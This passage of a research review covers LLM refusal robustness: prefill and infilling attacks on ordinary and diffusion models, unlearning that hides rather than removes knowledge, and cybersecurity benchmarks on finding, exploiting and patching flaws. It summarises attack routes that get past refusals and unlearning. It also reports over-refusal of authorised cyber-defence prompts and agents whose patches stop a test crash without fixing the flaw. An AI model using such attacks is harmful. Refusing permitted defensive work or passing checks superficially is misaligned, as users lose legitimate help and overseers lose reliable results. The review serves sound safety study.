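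Later work has found ways to reduce this dependence. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one method, a baseline for its own, that trains models on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal. Reasoning before the answer also helps. In the tests by Li and colleagues, when OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B answered immediately, a user-written beginning produced unsafe responses to as many as 35.2% of the requests in one benchmark. When the model reasoned first, it produced none. Reasoning helped less in most other models, and in some it raised the unsafe rate for ordinary requests, partly because the judge also counted harmful content in the reasoning.

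The two causes are hard to separate in practice because an infilling task involves both. It puts the request in a format that refusal training may not have covered well, and it removes the place where the model would usually apologize. The DeepSeek comparison cannot show which cause mattered more.

### Safety training for models that fill gaps

Diffusion language models offer a better test because they normally generate text by infilling. Such a model starts with a row of blanks, predicts a word for every blank at once, keeps some of those predictions, and repeats the process until no blanks remain. It may fill in the middle of a sentence before the beginning.

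In *A2D*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) measured the divergence between versions of one such model, LLaDA, with and without safety training, while it reproduced harmful answers. The divergence was high in the first steps and then fell quickly, whether the model filled the blanks from left to right, in order of confidence or at random. This resembles the weakness in ordinary models, where safety training mainly affects the first words of a response.

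More refusal training of the usual kind did little to reduce unsafe answers to infilling requests. It cut LLaDA's rate of unsafe answers from 14.6% to 5.0% on direct requests, but only from 82.9% to 79.6% on a test that surrounded the blanks with harmful text. On the same infilling test, the rate for a second model, Dream, rose from 84.4% to 85.4%.

Jeung and colleagues then hid a random share of the words in harmful answers and trained the models to put an end-of-text marker in every gap. With harmless text, they trained the models to restore the original words. The hidden share ranged from almost none to almost all of the words, so the models were trained to stop at every stage of a harmful answer. After this training, the unsafe rate on the infilling test was 1.3% for LLaDA and 0.0% for Dream. It also fell to nearly zero in a harder test that left only one sentence of a harmful text blank.

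This supports the idea that refusals extend to a format once training covers it. The protection was weaker against two methods of rewording a direct request, whose success rates against LLaDA fell from 77.5% to 12.3% and from 56.5% to 16.7%.

The training did little to hinder legitimate users in most of the tests. The trained models refused none of the harmless XSTest prompts, and their scores in mathematics and coding changed little. On 70 long prompts that looked harmful but were not, the share that LLaDA answered fell from 55.7% to 47.1%, while the share for a newer version, LLaDA-1.5, rose from 45.7% to 54.3%. The probability of the end-of-text marker can also be used to flag harmful requests early. At one threshold, the model rejected harmful requests six times faster while wrongly refusing 1.6% of the XSTest prompts. At a lower threshold, it rejected harmful requests faster still but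 wrongly refused more of the XSTest prompts.

*Beyond Token Positions* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examined why these models fail. In 98% of LLaDA's unsafe answers, a refusal word had been the leading candidate for at least one position, but other words usually displaced it before it became final. A refusal word became final in only 4.1% of unsafe answers, compared with 98% of safe ones.

Wang and colleagues also inserted a refusal sentence before generation began. In a version of LLaDA without safety training, this cut the unsafe rate from 86.26% to 7.67% when the sentence was at the start of the answer and to 41.85% when it was three-quarters of the way through. The unsafe rate therefore depends on both the timing and the position of the refusal. They used this result to design a method that needs no retraining and fixes a refusal word in place once it has remained a strong candidate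 for several steps. On their hardest infilling test, the method lowered the unsafe rate from 40.5% to 34.0% for LLaDA and from 26.5% to 12.75% for Dream.

### Refusing the defenders

The opposite error is to refuse a legitimate request. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, an American contest in which student teams protect live computer systems against professional attackers. The organisers had authorised all this work, so every refusal was in principle a false positive.

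The three models refused 12.2% of the prompts overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%. All three date from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening, which means closing off weaknesses before an attack, and 34.3% of requests about malware analysis, the two highest rates. They refused no requests to analyse logs, a task that requires few attack-related terms.

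The models refused 30.5% of prompts that contained any of 11 security terms, such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest. But the published rates imply that only about one prompt in twenty contained any of these terms, and that those prompts accounted for about an eighth of all refusals, so a reaction to these words alone cannot explain most refusals. Campbell and colleagues also tried to predict refusals statistically. They scored each predictor by the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen refused prompt above a randomly chosen answered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The terms and statements of authorisation together scored 0.572, while a numerical representation of each prompt's overall meaning scored 0.827. The models seem to have refused prompts that were similar in meaning to harmful ones, as a defender's questions about an attack often are.

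Models refused 21.8% of requests in which students stated that the work was authorised, compared with 11.6% of other requests. When a prompt with such a statement also contained a security term, the rate was 50.0%. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to treat these statements as unreliable because attackers falsely claim authorisation. Alternatively, students may have mentioned their authorisation mainly when they knew a request looked suspicious.

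Most of these comparisons are observational in this way. The prompts with security terms differed from those without, often in the task itself, even though the paper calls them semantically equivalent. The exception is a test in which Campbell and colleagues removed the statements of authorisation but kept the technical request, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence that the statements themselves provoked refusals, but the paper describes rewriting prompts that the models had already refused, and some of those might have been answered if resubmitted unchanged.

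The refusal rates are probably overstated as well. A program detected refusals by looking for typical phrases. In a sample of 200 responses, it counted 50% as refusals, while human annotators counted 35%.

More recent models still block security work, at least in some services. In *MobileCybench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents find vulnerabilities, the provider applied safety blocks in 25.0% of the runs with Claude Opus 4.8 and 42.4% of those with Claude Opus 5. None occurred with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol or the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which ran in different agent software. The agents had to show that a flaw could be triggered, which is closer to attack than most of the students' work, so a developer might intend some of these blocks. Of the 42 Opus 5 runs with blocks, 7 still succeeded.

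A refusal can reveal that code contains a flaw. *MOSAIC-Bench* (2026) recorded refusals that named the weakness in the requested code, and CrowdStrike's *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities* points out that defenders can act on such signals.

### What the answers were worth

Fewer refusals do not necessarily mean more harm. When Zhou and colleagues translated their requests into Chinese, Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusal rate fell from 71.4% to 58.6%, but its unsafe rate also fell, from 14.9% to 7.8%, so many of the additional answers must have been harmless. Rewording can also change what the user is asking for. The judge rated only 82.4% of the indirect questions as keeping the original intent, compared with more than 90% for each of the other reworded forms.

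Rates from different studies are also hard to compare. Young and Moody reviewed 13 sets of malicious code requests and found that they measured different things under the same name. None reported the standard statistic for agreement among several people labelling refusals. The choice of method can also change the rate greatly. Jeung and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both tested LLaDA, a diffusion model, with the same infilling attack on requests from the same benchmark. Before any new defence was added, Jeung and colleagues found an unsafe rate of 82.1%, while Wang and colleagues, using a different judge, found 8.63%. The improvement each study measured with its defence is more reliable than either starting figure.

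A refusal count also doesn't show whether the model or an external filter refused. In *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), the filter's share of refusals was 0%, 45% or 99%, depending on what the filter could read. *Willing but Unable* (2026) points out that a model that refuses can also look, from the outside, like one that lacks the ability.

These experiments can show that a model treats two forms of a request differently, but they seldom show capability gain. Zhou and colleagues' judge came closest to showing it because it checked for operationally useful content, but it read answers cut off after 256 tokens (roughly 200 words) and did not compare them with what other tools provide. In software, researchers can go further by running what the model produces.

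## Tests of whether removed knowledge returns under another question form

The effectiveness of unlearning and data filtering should depend less on the format of a request than that of refusal training, because they act on the model's knowledge. Researchers have tested this by changing the form of their questions.

### Absent and hidden knowledge

Knowledge is absent if the model does not encode it, and hidden if the model encodes it but does not show it when asked in the usual way. Hidden knowledge may return when a task does not resemble the unlearning examples, so only absent knowledge would stay unavailable under every reformulation.

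Removing a fact from a model is fully effective only if the model cannot derive the fact and the user does not supply it. A model that had never seen the rule for converting Fahrenheit to Celsius might still be able to derive it from the freezing point of water (32°F or 0°C) and the boiling point (212°F or 100°C). A user might also include the rule in the request.

Researchers cannot directly observe that a model lacks knowledge, so they look for signs that the knowledge is hidden. They change the question, read the model's internal activity, or train the model a little more to see whether the knowledge comes back suspiciously fast. A clear success shows that the knowledge was hidden, while repeated failures only make it more likely that the knowledge is gone.

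### How researchers score unlearning

Researchers usually give an unlearned model one test of what it should have lost and another of what it should have kept. For hazardous subjects, the first is often WMDP, a benchmark of four-option questions about knowledge related to weapons or cyberattacks but harmless in itself. The second is often MMLU, a general exam in 57 subjects.

Guessing earns 25% on a four-option test, so the raw score overstates what a model knows. Suppose the model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses evenly among the four options on the rest. Its accuracy *a* is then *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, which gives:

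*k* = (*a* − 0.25) / 0.75

The table applies this formula to results from *Cascade* (Yu, Duan and colleagues, 2026), which compared unlearning methods on the cybersecurity part of WMDP using Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model. RMU and PDU are earlier methods, and the paper introduces the Cascade method.

| Model | WMDP cybersecurity | Chance-corrected | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 40.36% | 20.5% | 62.21% |
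| After RMU | 30.65% | 7.5% | 61.16% |
| After PDU | 23.45% | −2.1% | 26.89% |
| After Cascade | 23.60% | −1.9% | 63.75% |

By this measure, the model initially knew only about a fifth of the answers, so there was little to remove. PDU and Cascade both reduced its accuracy to the level of guessing, but PDU did so by ruining the model, whose MMLU score also fell almost to chance. Cascade left general knowledge intact.

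A near-chance score on a multiple-choice test does not prove that the knowledge was removed. The model may have learned to avoid the right option in that format but still be able to state the fact in a sentence.

A score above chance also does not prove knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP. The formula would convert that score to 28% of answers known, although the strategy does not involve reading the questions.

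### Early evidence that unlearning hides knowledge

"Who's Harry Potter" (2023) was one of the first language models trained to forget specific material. Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich made it by training Llama-2-7B-Chat on text in which generic content replaced material specific to the Harry Potter books. They then had the model continue passages about the books, and GPT-4 scored the continuations for familiarity with the books. The model scored 77% lower than the original.

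*Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested the same model in other ways. Familiarity stayed low in Spanish and Russian, though the original model also did poorly in those languages. Familiarity rose when the prompt included the opening lines of the first book or a summary. Switching to trivia questions made the largest difference. The unlearned model did slightly better than the original on short-answer questions and almost as well on questions with two options. Simple detectors trained on its internal activity also identified the right answers to easy questions as accurately as they did in the original model.

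The training here had changed how the model handled completion tasks, but ordinary questions still recovered the removed knowledge. Unlearning can therefore be as specific to a format as refusal training, and it does not always protect best against direct questions.

In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) tested two methods of removing knowledge of hazardous subjects from Llama-3-8B and another small model. LLMU trains a model to make the targeted text less probable, while RMU scrambles the model's internal activity when it reads such text. Doshi and Stickland then altered the WMDP questions by translating them, rephrasing them, replacing technical terms or putting solved questions on unrelated subjects before them. Finally, they trained the unlearned models for 1,000 steps on ordinary web text. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B.

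| Method and subject | Before unlearning | Plain question | Most effective altered question | After training on web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU, biology | 71.0% | 3.0% | 37.4% | 72.7% |
| RMU, biology | 71.0% | 10.8% | 21.3% | 72.0% |
| LLMU, cybersecurity | 46.6% | 1.0% | 17.8% | 47.1% |
| RMU, cybersecurity | 46.6% | 6.0% | 16.4% | 46.8% |

A model that knew nothing and guessed would score about 25%, so a score of 3.0% means that the model was mostly not answering. After LLMU, it got 59.4% of the biology questions it did answer right, and the two figures together imply that it answered only about one question in twenty. Translating the questions into Hindi mainly got the model to answer again. It answered about three-quarters of the translated questions and got 48.6% of those right.

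After RMU, altering the questions revealed much less. The model correctly answered 29.6% of the plain biology questions and 30.4% of the altered ones, little better than guessing. Training on web text restored the score to 72.0%, so someone who tested only altered questions might have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was gone. The web text may contain some biology, but hardly enough to teach the model the whole subject in 1,000 steps. Doshi and Stickland conclude that both methods teach a model a filter and leave the information in place. Anyone with a copy of the model could run the training test, but a user who can only send requests could not.

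### Newer methods and more persistent questions

Many later experiments use TOFU, a dataset of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers train a model on all the authors and then try to remove its knowledge of a subset. Because the authors are fictional, a second model trained without that subset shows what complete removal would look like.

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) removed information about two authors, the subjects of 40 questions, from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Forget Quality, the standard measure, compares the unlearned model's behaviour on plain questions with that of a model trained without information about the two authors. A score near 1 means the two models' behaviour is statistically similar.

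A second language model then wrote altered questions and revised those that failed. The altered questions fell into eight categories: role-play, appeals to authority, inserted system instructions, direct questions, hypothetical questions, multiple choice, structured step-by-step reasoning, and completion. A third model scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a recovery. The table gives the recovery rates for the four methods that Gupta and colleagues tested this way.

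| Method | Forget Quality | Direct | Multiple choice | Completion | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 77.5% | 47.5% | 72.5% | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 80.0% | 50.0% | 77.5% | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 80.0% | 45.0% | 75.0% | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 82.5% | 70.0% | 95.0% | 84.3% |

The model averaged 87.5% before unlearning, so by this measure the methods had removed very little. RMU was the only method after which completion recovered more than direct questions. For the other three methods, the chance to revise a failed attempt may have mattered more than the type of task. Multiple choice recovered the least after every method, which is a reason not to rely on multiple-choice benchmarks alone.

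Some of the recoveries may be guesses. In one example from Gupta and colleagues, the unlearned model correctly says that an author surnamed Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. A model that had never encountered this author might well say the same. A human annotator checked ten responses and agreed with the judge on seven. The judge had counted two plausible but wrong answers as recoveries and missed one real recovery. The rates for a model trained without the two authors would show how much guessing contributes, but Gupta and colleagues compare the unlearned model with the model before unlearning.

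They also translated the plain questions into seven languages, and only 2.95% of the responses counted as leaks. But they measured leaks by word overlap with the correct answer, which would miss correct replies in other scripts if the models answered in the language of the question. They found no leaks in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese. The low rate is therefore weak evidence that translation doesn't bring back removed knowledge.

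### What Cascade improved

Yu and colleagues designed Cascade to reduce hidden knowledge as well as visible answers. It weakens the components of the model that are most active on the targeted facts, makes the model's internal representations of those facts harder to tell apart, and lowers the probability of the correct answers.

They removed knowledge of 20 of the TOFU authors and then asked about those authors with 4,400 fixed questions in five categories: the original question, a paraphrase, an indirect question, a question with partial clues, and an explicit request to reproduce the answer. They counted exact answers and measured word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The figures below are averages over the five categories.

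| Model | Exact answers | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 9.27% | 0.445 |
| Trained without the 20 authors | 0.32% | 0.304 |
| After NPO | 0.00% | 0.268 |
| After RMU | 0.62% | 0.288 |
| After Cascade | 0.10% | 0.043 |

The control, in the second row, is a model that was never trained on the authors. Its overlap was still 0.304, because answers to the same question tend to share words. By this standard, NPO and RMU had succeeded, yet Gupta and colleagues recovered facts from both in more than 70% of attempts. The two studies removed different numbers of authors and counted success differently. *Cascade* also used questions fixed in advance, while Gupta and colleagues' questioner kept revising the questions that failed. A fixed set of altered questions can therefore greatly underestimate what a persistent user would recover.

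Cascade reduced overlap to far below that of the model that had never seen the authors. A model that lacked the facts would still make plausible guesses, so the low overlap suggests that Cascade suppresses anything resembling an answer.

A completion test in the same paper supports this reading. Extraction strength measures how little of the correct answer a model needs before it can produce the rest, so a score of 0.9 means the first tenth is enough. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the score was 0.89 before unlearning, 0.18 after Cascade and 0.06 for the model trained without the authors. For another small model, Qwen3-4B, the scores were 0.83, 0.47 and 0.09. After Cascade, Qwen3-4B could still finish an answer, on average, when given about half of it. Yu and colleagues rank Cascade first for this model on their combined measure of forgetting, but that measure leaves out extraction strength,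 on which RMU scored 0.07, much lower than Cascade.

They also trained a version of the Llama model simply to say that it did not know the answers. On plain questions, its replies had almost no overlap with the correct answers (0.03, compared with 0.02 for Cascade), but its extraction strength was 0.71. This is a simple case of hidden knowledge, since the model could complete a fact from a short beginning even though it replied to the plain question that it did not know.

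Yu and colleagues altered only the questions about the invented authors. Their cybersecurity result, the fall from 40.36% to 23.60%, comes from the multiple-choice test alone, so nobody knows whether it would hold if the questions changed.

### Leaving the knowledge out from the start

Data filtering avoids having to find and remove what a model has already learned. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without material related to biological threats. The filter flagged documents with at least two terms from a list. Its stricter form removed all flagged documents, about 8% of the total. In its weaker form, a classifier kept some of the harmless ones in the data for the last phase of training. Filtering had little effect on general benchmark scores.

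Because the longest option is so often correct in WMDP, O'Brien and colleagues made two stricter tests. For the first, they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. The second was a completion-style test that never showed the model the options together. They measured the probability the model assigned to each answer as a continuation of the question, adjusted for length, and counted the question as correct if the right answer scored highest.

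The filtered models scored at about chance on the completion-style test. They did somewhat better on the multiple-choice test, where circuit breaking was more effective. Circuit breaking is a method related to unlearning that redirects a trained model's internal activity when it reads hazardous text. An attack on the models' internal activity raised their multiple-choice scores but not their completion scores. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the attack taught the models tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

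The filtered models differed most clearly from the unlearned ones after further training. When the researchers trained the models on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology, circuit breaking soon stopped working, much as LLMU and RMU had in 2024, but the filtered models' scores did not change. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of text about the filtered subject, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. These results are what one would expect if the filtered models largely lacked the knowledge.

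Filtering did not stop the models from using information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood further training on the subject combined with the abstract in the prompt.

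In repair, diffing and reconstruction tasks, the user supplies material that may contain the missing fact. O'Brien and colleagues note that a model with a search tool may add little in such cases, since a person could run the same search. But filtering out a subject does not remove the model's general ability to assemble fragments that the user could not assemble alone.

They also think this limit could be useful, because a company that runs its own model could filter a dual-use subject out of the training data and give only trusted users access to a database on it. The same model could then serve a virologist and a member of the public differently, without relying on a classifier to recognise every form of a forbidden question.

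### From small models to Kimi K3.1 Pro

All the models in these studies have between one and eight billion parameters, far fewer than leading models. A larger model may separate subjects more cleanly, which would make removal easier, but it may also be better at deriving a missing fact from what remains. Tests that use invented authors cannot detect this second problem, because a fictional person's birthplace does not follow from anything else the model knows. Real technical knowledge overlaps with related subjects, so a model may be able to work out what was removed. Most of these tests also ask for facts, while the concern in cybersecurity is whether a model can carry out a task.

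The Chinese developer Moonshot AI ran a test at a much larger scale with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026 as an open-weight model that anyone can download and modify. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had 2.8 trillion parameters. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the new model's training and compared how well it and a version trained with that material could exploit real software flaws.

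| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The new training would have raised the score by 57.2 percentage points, and removing the material reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Moonshot said it aimed to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. The small cut helped meet that aim, since it lowered the model's score from above that of DeepSeek's model to below it. But it failed to remove the model's hacking ability, since the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3.

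General coding skill plausibly explains much of the remainder. The released model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Exploiting a flaw requires reading unfamiliar code, running it and correcting failed attempts, all of which a model can learn from ordinary programming.

But the comparison leaves two other explanations open. One is that the model already knew a good deal about attacks. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that the model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training, so the cuts did not make it ignorant from the start, unlike the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. Kimi K3 already had considerable ability. In an evaluation by the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, published by NIST, the US standards agency, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack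 on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. The later training may have made Kimi K3.1 Pro better at using what it had already learned about attacks.

The other possibility is that useful material stayed in the training data under another label. For example, a lesson on repairing a vulnerability also explains the vulnerability. To separate the three explanations, Moonshot would have to filter the base model's data as well and then give the model the same later training. If the score stayed high, general skill would be the likely cause. Removing the remaining ability might then also remove much of the model's skill at repairing software, since finding a flaw and fixing it draw on many of the same skills.

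## Cybersecurity benchmarks that compare finding, exploiting and fixing a flaw

Most developers want their models to repair software but not to find flaws for attackers. Such a policy works only if a model can repair software without revealing flaws that attackers could use. Several benchmarks test both finding and fixing the same flaws, and some also test exploiting them, so their scores show how closely these abilities are connected.

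A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone use a program in a way its owner does not permit. An exploit is an input or program that takes advantage of the flaw, and a patch is a change to the code that removes it. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Lunary, a platform for AI developers. Lunary's code did not check that a project belonged to the user's organisation before deleting it. An exploit deletes another organisation's project, and the patch adds the missing check. The patch is only a few words long, but anyone who reads it learns what was wrong with the old version.

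### Three tasks on the same flaws

BountyBench contains 40 vulnerabilities from 25 systems, including Lunary. Organisations had offered rewards of $10 to $30,485 for them. Each vulnerability comes with three tasks. In Detect, an AI agent receives the code and must find a vulnerability and prove it with a working exploit. In Exploit, the agent receives a description of one vulnerability and must write an exploit that passes a given test. In Patch, it receives a description and must change the code so that a prepared exploit fails and the program still works.

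Zhang and colleagues tested eight agents and gave each up to three attempts per task. Five were custom agents that worked only through typed commands, and the other three were commercial coding tools.

| Agent | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI with o3 | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% |
| Codex CLI with o4-mini | 5.0% | 32.5% | 90.0% |
| Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
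| Five custom agents | 0% to 5.0% | 37.5% to 67.5% | 35.0% to 60.0% |

All these models are now outdated, but later work starts from the gap between the first and last columns. An agent that could fix nine out of ten flaws from a description could find only one in eight by itself. When the researchers named only the general type of weakness, the total value of the flaws that the agents found rose from $9,700 to $18,705.

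Refusal rates varied with the software around the model. The model o3 refused on safety grounds 14.1% of the time in Codex CLI and 0.37% of the time in a custom agent, while o4-mini refused 11.2% of the time in Codex CLI. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the prompts caused the difference. Codex CLI's built-in prompt included an instruction to be safe, while their own prompt described the user as a cybersecurity expert working on a bug bounty. By contrast, Campbell and colleagues found that statements of authorisation from student defenders were associated with more refusals. Neither study settles how models treat such statements, since the two agents Zhang and colleagues compared also had different tools.

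Detection has improved greatly since then. *Antiproof* (2026) describes a specialised system that found 44 of 46 BountyBench vulnerabilities (96%), while the best earlier result its creators knew of was 20%. The comparison with 2025 is loose because they counted a flaw as found if the system's report matched the known one, even without a working exploit. The system also found 64 of 66 flaws in a second set that became public in 2025 and 2026, after the training cutoffs of some of the models.

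### What a hint is worth

EVMbench gives the clearest evidence on how much of the difficulty of fixing a flaw comes from finding it. OpenAI released it in February 2026 with the crypto investment firm Paradigm and the security firm OtterSec. It covers smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often control large sums of money. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes three tasks that match BountyBench's, except that agents in Patch mode start without a description of the flaw.

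The best agent at finding vulnerabilities found 45.6% of them, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*. A different agent, GPT-5.3-Codex, exploited the most, 72.2%, and fixed 41.5%. The gap between exploiting and fixing may be bad news for defenders, but the tasks also differ in how easily an agent can tell when it has finished. OpenAI explains that an attacking agent can keep trying until it has drained the funds, whereas an agent looking for flaws sometimes stops after the first one.

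The researchers then gave agents hints. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 fixed 90.2% of the flaws when told which mechanism was broken. The EVMbench paper concludes that the difficulty of patching "can largely be attributed to the difficulty of vulnerability discovery in large repositories." The Decoder gives the fix rate as 39% without hints and 94% with them. The second figure presumably reflects a more detailed hint.

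A simple relation connects these numbers:

P(fix) = P(find) × P(fix given found)

If the 39% and the 90.2% come from the same model and tasks, the agent finds about 43% of the flaws (0.39 / 0.902). Out of 100 flaws, it would find 43 and fix 39. Of the 61 it failed to fix, it would have missed 57 and been unable to write a patch for only 4.

That 43% is an inference, and direct measurements were lower. When Peng and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 on the Detect task, it found between 24.2% and 28.3% of the flaws, depending on how much reasoning they allowed. The gap may be partly because the tasks cover different flaws. According to TechInformed's *OpenAI and Paradigm launch EVMbench to test AI agents on smart contracts*, EVMbench uses smaller selections for Patch and Exploit than for Detect. An agent may also search harder when it has to produce a working fix than when it has to write a report.

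OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, reviewed the dataset and found at least four flaws labelled high-severity that nobody could exploit in practice. About 36 of the 40 code collections also date from before August 2025, so some models' training data may include the flaws and their fixes. These problems cast more doubt on the exact percentages than on the effect of the hint, because the same flaws were tested with and without it, and a few mislabelled cases could not explain a rise from 39% to 90%.

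A topic-based restriction can apply to two kinds of request for a patch. If the user already knows the flaw and describes it, the model only has to fix it. Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 treat the repair of simple or already identified vulnerabilities as benign. If the user supplies only the code and asks the model to fix whatever is wrong, the model must also find the flaw. Many real requests fall between these two, since a bug report may describe a symptom without its cause.

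### When the relation misleads

The relation is true by definition if the agent finds every flaw before fixing it and the last factor is measured on the flaws it found. Researchers usually measure that factor on a fixed set of flaws that they give to the agent, which can produce a different value. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) provides the figures to check this because it reports tests of the same agents with and without help on 920 past vulnerabilities from 139 open-source projects. The help consisted of an input that triggered the flaw and a report of the resulting crash. Without it, an agent received only the code and had to find a flaw, trigger it and fix it.

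| Model | Fixes a flaw it receives | Finds a flaw | Finds and fixes one | Share of found flaws fixed | Prediction from the first two columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 67.9% | 65.9% | 97.1% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 47.4% | 43.8% | 92.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 39.7% | 37.9% | 95.5% | 33.4% |

The last two columns are calculated from the others by division and multiplication. Each prediction is too low by four to seven percentage points, because the agents fixed the flaws they had found more reliably than those they were given. They could look for any flaw in the program, and most of those they found were not the one the benchmark was built around. GPT-5.4 found and fixed a flaw in 65.9% of the tasks, but its patch also stopped the original crash in only 22.2%. Flaws that an agent can find unaided are probably also easier to fix.

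In the same experiment, Shi and colleagues limited each attempt to $10, then removed the limit for Claude Opus 4.6. The model's rate of finding flaws rose from 39.7% to 66.3%, while its rate of fixing the flaws it received rose only from 84.1% to 85.8%.

A model that remembers a patch can also fix a flaw without finding it. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents' patches for 300 known flaws with the developers' original patches. On average, 25% of the agents' patches were nearly identical to the originals, compared with 11% when the models saw only the faulty code and could not explore the project. Greater access seems to have helped the models recall the fixes, although a model can also produce a nearly identical patch without recall when the repair is short and obvious.

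Ordinary programming tests have the same problem. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that, for some tasks, every leading model tested could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem statement. However, Shi and colleagues found no significant difference in how often models found and fixed flaws disclosed before and after their training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5 found and fixed 19.4% of the older flaws and 18.8% of the newer ones. GPT-5.2's rates were further apart, at 21.7% and 13.0%, but the difference could still have been due to chance.

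Memorisation matters more for the benchmark score than for the restriction. When a model recalls a published fix, the benchmark records a success, but the capability gain is small because the flaw was already public and anyone running an updated version of the software is safe from it.

### Patches that only stop the crash

A patch can also pass a test without removing the flaw. Shen and colleagues describe a case in which the error was in the part of a program that prepares instructions, but the crash happened later, in the part that carries them out. The developers fixed the first part, while the AI agent added a check where the crash happened. The check prevented that crash, but the program still produced faulty instructions and sometimes wrong results.

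Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, changed code along the path to the crash in 64% of the cases where the developers had made their repair somewhere else. Shen and colleagues therefore built PatchBench from 213 flaws whose cause lies away from the crash. They moved old flaws into newer versions of the software and altered the surrounding code so that a remembered patch would no longer fit. They tested each patch with the original crashing input, with other inputs that trigger the same flaw, and with harmless inputs that the program should still handle correctly.

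| Agent | Stops the original crash | Also stops related crashes | Passes all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |

Checking only the original crash inflated the success rate by a factor of 1.83 on average across all 11 agents. The high repair rates in BountyBench, EVMbench and CyberGym-E2E come from less thorough tests than these, so P(fix given found) is probably lower than they suggest. PatchBench, however, makes fixing look harder than it is, because it excludes by design flaws whose cause is easy to locate from the crash.

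An agent in PatchBench starts with a crash report, so it knows that a flaw exists and has an input that triggers it, but it still has to find the cause. The flaw has been only partly found, so the repair task includes some discovery even when the user has supplied proof that it exists.

Repairing a flaw well may also require attacking it. The system in *P2Patch* (2026) writes a patch and then tries to defeat it. In 41 of 101 runs, it found another way to trigger a flaw after its patch had blocked the first. *ExploreRepair* (2026) uses several agents to repair a flaw from the code and a hint about its location, and one of them focuses on building a working demonstration of the flaw. A service that allows patches but refuses such demonstrations, as OpenAI does with the public version of Astra, therefore denies defenders one of the best ways to check a repair. Defenders can still run their own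 tests, but the people who most need an AI model to write a patch may be the least able to test it.

### Repairing flaws that nobody has named

If a service allows people to ask for the repair of unidentified flaws, how often current models find flaws matters more than any hint experiment from early 2026. The closest measure of this is *CWE-bench* (November 2026), in which Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues planted new vulnerabilities in real open-source software and asked agents to audit the code and repair it. The instructions described the system and the kinds of attack it should withstand, but not the weakness, its location or the number of places to fix.

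The benchmark has 250 tasks in eight programming languages and covers 185 types of weakness. A repair succeeds only if it blocks the prepared exploits and the software still passes its tests. The researchers also made sure that the published fix for the software's older, real vulnerability would not pass, and they kept 150 of the tasks private. Memorised patches should therefore be a much smaller problem than in earlier benchmarks.

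| Model | Repaired on a single attempt | Repaired at least once in four attempts | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 79.2% | $1.85 |
| Muse Wonder | 66.1% | 78.8% | $2.73 |
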